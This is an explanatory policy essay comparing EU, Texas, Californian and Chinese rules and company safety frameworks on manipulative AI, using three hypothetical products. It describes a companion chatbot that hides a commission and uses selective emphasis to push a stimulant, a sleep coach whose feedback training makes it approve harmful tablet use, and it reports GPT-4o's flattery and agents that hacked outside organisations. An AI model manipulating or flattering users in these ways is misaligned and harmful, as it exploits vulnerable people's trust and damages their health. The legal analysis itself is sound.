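The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions, and the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. It would probably cover a chatbot that secretly promotes an addictive drug, and might cover one that learned in training to encourage drug use. It would usually not cover an honest alcohol advertisement, even if most of its viewers were heavy drinkers. Texas's law requires proof of intent, and California's law on companion chatbots is mainly about suicide and protecting children. AI companies also have rules against manipulation, but their formal risk thresholds mostly concern deliberate misuse on a very large scale.

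Three invented products help to compare these rules:

- The companion app from earlier sections earns a hidden commission on a stimulant. It makes only true statements about the drug but never mentions dependence.
- A sleep coach is a chatbot whose maker wants only to help people sleep. The maker keeps training it on users' ratings, and over a year it goes from discouraging extra sleeping tablets to approving of them.
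- A whisky advertisement is accurate and clearly labelled. The distiller asks a social media platform to find people who resemble its best customers, so most of the viewers are heavy drinkers.

### What the EU ban requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the practices that the law prohibits. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, divide the resulting ban into four conditions:

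1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use, or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

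All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The three products easily meet the first, since the platform that shows the whisky advertisement uses AI to choose its viewers.

The companion app probably meets the second condition, because it hides its commission and uses a lonely man's trust to sell to him. One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements and push them into very harmful financial decisions. It would not be a defence that every message was true, because the guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

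The sleep coach is harder to classify because of the word "purposefully". In its guidelines, the European Commission says the ban can cover manipulation that no human intended, including techniques that a system learns because training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues demonstrated almost exactly this kind of learning with simulated users. But the guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and they don't explain how to tell learned manipulation from the incidental kind. If the sleep coach approved of extra tablets mainly when users seemed dependent on it, that would suggest a learned technique, whereas occasional bad advice with no such pattern would look more like ordinary error.

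A court might also read the word more narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of Article 5, because breaching it interferes most with other people's freedom and leads to the highest fines.

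The whisky advertisement probably does not meet the second condition. The European Commission does not regard advertising as manipulative in itself, and allows AI to personalise it. But it objects to secretly inferring shoppers' emotions in order to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The platform might therefore break the law if it detected that a customer was struggling not to drink and showed him the advertisement at that moment, but probably not if it merely found receptive viewers.

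### Impaired decisions and significant harm

In the European Commission's view, a person making an informed decision needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour. The companion app's user did not know about the risk of dependence or the commission payment. A regulator could act before he took the drug, because the system only has to be likely to distort behaviour in this way.

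Regulators would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets, but when manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider particular individuals instead. This matters for the sleep coach, because harmful advice to 2% of its users might barely affect the average user.

One of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot, closely resembles the sleep coach. It exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. Some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The European Commission would treat this chatbot as banned if its maker had not taken adequate precautions, even if the maker had only wanted to promote healthy living.

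The Act does not define significant harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether several smaller effects add up. Drug dependence would almost certainly qualify, even if it took months to develop. But the European Commission writes that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". It excludes harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's private life. The sleep coach's maker would therefore probably argue that a user's dependence resulted from a divorce, or from a doctor who kept renewing the prescription.

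Article 5 permits manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. For example, the guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, on the grounds that the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. The Act therefore prohibits process harm only where serious outcome harm is likely. Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will find that too weak, although other EU laws may still apply.

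| Condition | Companion app | Sleep coach | Whisky advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Probably | Depends on whether the bad advice was learned or incidental, and on the maker's precautions | Probably not |
| Impaired decision | Probably | Yes for some users, but hard to prove | Probably not |
| Significant harm | Yes, if dependence is reasonably likely | Yes, for users who become dependent or overdose | Possible, but a prohibited technique must have caused it |

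### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. But a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because under the law, people in these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves.

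The list does not include loneliness, which the European Commission says is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult using a companion app would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation, while a 15-year-old using the same app would be covered because of his age.

Heavy drinkers are not a listed group either. Some are alcohol-dependent, and a lawyer might argue that long-term dependence is a disability. The guidelines define disability as a lasting physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders full participation in society. They don't mention addiction, so the argument is uncertain. The lawyer would also have to show that the platform had exploited the dependence, and its software might only have predicted who would buy whisky.

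The guidelines are stricter about poverty. One of their examples of exploitation is using AI to advertise predatory loans in low-income postcodes. Accidental bias against poor people does not automatically count as exploitation, but it can if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, expects serious harm and fails to correct the problem. A similar rule for addiction would help in cases like the earlier example of a betting advertisement shown mostly to people trying to stop gambling.

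### Penalties and enforcement

Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the limit is whichever is lower, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). If the companion app's maker had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €140,000, which might be less than it had earned in commissions. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, which could be a more serious threat to a small seller than the fine.

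The ban applies to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems. It also covers freely downloadable models, which the Act otherwise largely exempts. A seller could not avoid the ban by running an open model on its own computers.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the European Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee the rest. A national authority would normally handle a companion app that ran on another company's model, while the AI Office would handle an AI system on a very large social media platform.

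Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it did not apply until 2 August 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. The Next Web reported that the EU unit that supervises the most advanced models had 36 people.

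The first known uses of these powers concerned matters other than manipulation. On 29 August the AI Office formally asked model developers for information about safety, security and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the start of enforcement also brought tools for complaints and whistleblowers, so people who suspect manipulation can report it.

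The European Commission decided in May that it was too early to change the list of banned practices, citing a lack of practical experience in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states consulted agreed. In a public consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted people who had not answered the question as considering the list sufficient, so the remaining respondents were not necessarily satisfied with it.

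Stakeholders repeatedly raised concerns about companion apps and mental-health chatbots. The European Commission believes Article 5 may already cover the most harmful ones, and that chatbots marketed as treatment for a specific condition would probably count as medical devices. Most other self-help chatbots fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which covers systems that must meet strict requirements before sale. The sleep coach could therefore face much heavier regulation if its maker advertised it as a treatment for insomnia than if it offered general advice about rest. The Commission promised to monitor such products and gather more evidence.

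Legislators can act faster when a harm is easy to identify. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent were banned on 2 December 2026. An investigator can recognise such an image by looking at it, but would find it much harder to judge whether six weeks of friendly messages about a stimulant were manipulative.

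### Texas, California and China

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a much narrower ban. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or criminal activity. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

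Whether the Texas law would cover the companion app depends on the drug. Buying a controlled stimulant without a prescription is a crime, so an app designed to encourage such purchases would probably break the Texas law. The law would probably not apply to an app that encouraged buying a legal supplement, because "physical self-harm" most naturally means deliberate injury. For the same reason, it would probably not apply to an AI system that promoted a lawfully prescribed opioid, as Purdue's representatives once did. The law would not cover the sleep coach, because its maker did not intend the harm, or the product in the whisky example, because an adult who drinks whisky at home commits no crime.

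Requiring proof of intent protects developers from being held responsible for output they couldn't foresee, since a chatbot that answers millions of questions will sometimes give terrible advice. But it also gives companies a reason not to check what their chatbots say. If the sleep coach's maker never checks what the chatbot tells dependent users, it will be almost impossible to prove that the company wanted them to take more tablets.

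California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without proving intent.

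None of these duties concerns the promotion of drugs. The companion app could disclose that it was AI, direct suicidal users to a helpline and still praise the stimulant every evening. Its user already knew that it was a chatbot but did not know that it earned a commission.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, regulate the relationship between user and AI more closely. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft published in December 2025 barred providers from inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps. It also barred them from designing services to create dependence or control users' psychology, and required them to intervene when users showed signs of extreme emotion or addiction.

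The draft's wording would fit the companion app well, and its clause on unreasonable decisions did not separately require proof of intent. The duty to look for signs of dependence could also reveal problems with the sleep coach, if the coach was human-like enough to qualify. But the draft had drawbacks that the American laws avoid. A provider must watch its users' emotional state closely to notice dependence, and it could use the same information to exploit them. The draft also went far beyond protecting users from manipulation by banning content that the state considers harmful to national interests or social order.

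| Rule | Proof of intent | Companion app | Sleep coach | Whisky advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Not required | Probably caught | Possibly caught | Probably not caught |
| Texas | Required | Caught if the drug purchase is illegal | Not caught | Not caught |
| California, SB 243 | Not required | Not caught for promoting the drug | Not caught | Not caught |
| China, 2025 draft | Not expressly required | Probably caught | Possibly caught, if human-like | Not caught as an ordinary advertisement |

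### Rules on the advertisement itself

Older laws may be more useful against the companion app than any of these, because a regulator would not have to prove manipulation. US law prohibits using the internet to advertise illegal sales of controlled drugs. EU countries must ban advertisements to the public for prescription medicines and for medicines containing internationally controlled narcotic or psychotropic substances. If the stimulant belonged to one of these categories, promoting it could be illegal even if the chatbot described the risks fairly.

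Tobacco rules depend more on the medium. The EU prohibits tobacco advertising in newspapers, on radio and in online services, with limited exceptions such as trade publications. The United States has banned cigarette commercials from television and radio since 1971 but still allows some other forms of advertising. Such bans are associated with fewer people starting to smoke, as an earlier section described.

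Alcohol advertising is widely legal. EU media law forbids audiovisual alcohol advertisements that target minors or encourage immoderate drinking, and some countries have stricter rules. The EU rule restricts the message but not which adults receive it. An advertisement showing a bottle of whisky and its price would not break this rule, even if a platform delivered it mostly to people who drank a bottle a day.

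The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, deals more directly with how advertisements are delivered. It prohibits platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, including health data, and from using profiling to target advertisements at minors. A platform that labelled users as alcohol-dependent and sold advertisers access to them would probably break the rule on sensitive data. The software behind the whisky advertisement might not need such a label, because it could predict from past purchases who was likely to buy again. It is a difficult legal question whether a prediction that happens to pick out dependent drinkers counts as health data.

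Very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to public health and to users' physical and mental well-being. The European Commission says these assessments should consider how advertising and recommendation algorithms contribute to those risks. This is one of the few rules that require a company to study its effect on a whole population, but it would not cover a small companion app.

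Consumer law also covers smaller sellers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and, unlike Article 5, does not require significant harm. A seller can breach it by leaving out important information or hiding the commercial purpose of a message, and the companion app probably does both.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving that the company meant to deceive. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and failing to disclose a commission could qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can count as substantial,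 whereas under the EU guidelines on Article 5, the effect on the individual should be significant.

The EU plans to strengthen its consumer rules with a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at problems such as addictive design and unfair personalisation. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the law will not take effect for some time.

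### The free-speech objection

Laws against manipulative AI restrict what companies may communicate and what people may read. A government that can punish "manipulation" might use that power against opinions it dislikes. A vague rule could also lead cautious companies to stop their chatbots from discussing drugs at all, even to give the safety information that Samuel Nelson first asked for.

American courts take free-speech objections seriously even when the speech is advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. The court applied this test in 2001 to strike down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor advertising for smokeless tobacco and cigars near schools. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it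 struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Purdue had used such records to choose which doctors to visit. A law against targeting receptive people with truthful advertisements might face the same difficulty.

The objection is much weaker for the companion app. Under *Central Hudson*, the constitution does not protect advertising that is misleading or promotes an illegal transaction. A legislature could also require a seller to disclose its commission, which would give users more information. If a plaintiff complains that a company trained its chatbot on a reward that favours dependent users, a court might treat the case as one about defective design instead of speech. A federal judge in Florida accepted part of this reasoning in 2025 when she declined, early in a case against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected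 speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before there was a definitive ruling.

The whisky advertisement remains the hardest to restrict because it gives accurate information about a legal product to adults who may want it. A rule letting people opt out of alcohol advertising would probably be easier to defend than a ban on showing it to heavy drinkers. It would preserve choice for people who enjoy whisky and help those trying to stop drinking, at least if they remembered to opt out.

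### What AI companies forbid

AI companies set their own limits in safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities and in rules for customers. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of the company's effort to measure such abilities.

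This threshold concerns deliberate misuse. A drug cartel that used a model to recruit millions of users might exceed it. An AI sleep coach that slowly became too indulgent probably would not, even though its maker could prevent that harm more easily than the harm caused by the cartel.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions long conversations in which people do not notice the influence. Signatories that develop the most advanced models promise to assess this risk before release and keep it at an acceptable level.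 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

Following the code is voluntary, but developers have a legal duty to manage systemic risks, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. The code's emphasis on large populations suits the question of drug use better than a test of individual harm would. However, the word "strategic" suggests a deliberate campaign, so it's unclear how much attention developers must give to unintended persuasion.

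OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. Under the new version, it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

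There is a reasonable case for this decision. A single "persuasiveness" score would be a poor measure of danger, because people's behaviour depends on the product, the audience and the surrounding institutions. OpenAI also has better tools against propaganda networks than pre-release tests. But the framework's criteria fit slow harms badly. Drug dependence develops over months and is not always irreversible, yet the opioid crisis killed far more people than the framework's definition of severe harm requires. Less than two weeks after announcing the change, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it had no test for sycophancy.

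Company rules for model behaviour are in some ways stricter than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should act, prohibits flattering users or steering them in pursuit of a hidden agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, or selective emphasis. The companion app used selective emphasis, which few laws address directly. The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's aims, which its models do not always meet.

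OpenAI's usage policies, updated in October 2025, also forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or deal in illicit goods. If the companion app ran on an OpenAI model, the company could close the maker's account without going to court. But OpenAI would first have to notice the problem among an enormous number of ordinary conversations. A seller could also escape OpenAI's control by switching to a model it had downloaded.

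### Small effects on many people

These rules work best against a seller who sets out to manipulate people, and are much weaker when a system influences many people slightly without anyone intending it.

Suppose the sleep coach has two million users, and 1% of them would become dependent on sleeping tablets over a year anyway. The chatbot's indulgence raises the figure to 1.01%, adding 200 cases for a total of 20,200. Each extra case could be a serious harm under Article 5, and the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot suggests that it's enough if some users can be expected to follow dangerous advice. But a dependent user picked at random would have only about a 1% chance of having been harmed by the chatbot. Unless his chat history was unusually revealing, he would struggle to prove in court that the chatbot caused his dependence.

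Statistics would not help much either, because detecting a rise from 1% to 1.01% takes about 16 million people in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier. The maker could run an experiment on all its users and still miss the effect. A regulator would have to judge the sleep coach by its conversations, checking whether it approved of extra tablets and whether it did so more often with dependent users.

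Article 5 provides some basis for this, because a company's precautions affect whether the ban applies. An authority could ask the maker whether it had tested the chatbot with simulated users who were dependent on tablets, repeated the tests after each round of training, and compared whole months of advice instead of single replies. A maker that had done none of this would find it harder to argue that the drift was incidental. But the authority would first need a reason to investigate, and 200 extra cases spread across several countries might never provide one.

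These rules are even further from covering the whisky advertisement. If it led each of a million heavy drinkers to have one more drink a week, it would add 52 million drinks a year and probably some deaths. Yet no single drink would be a significant harm, the advertisement would not have deceived any viewer, and the distiller could truthfully say that it had advertised a legal product to people who liked it. A tax on alcohol or a limit on all alcohol advertising could reduce the total harm without requiring proof of manipulation.
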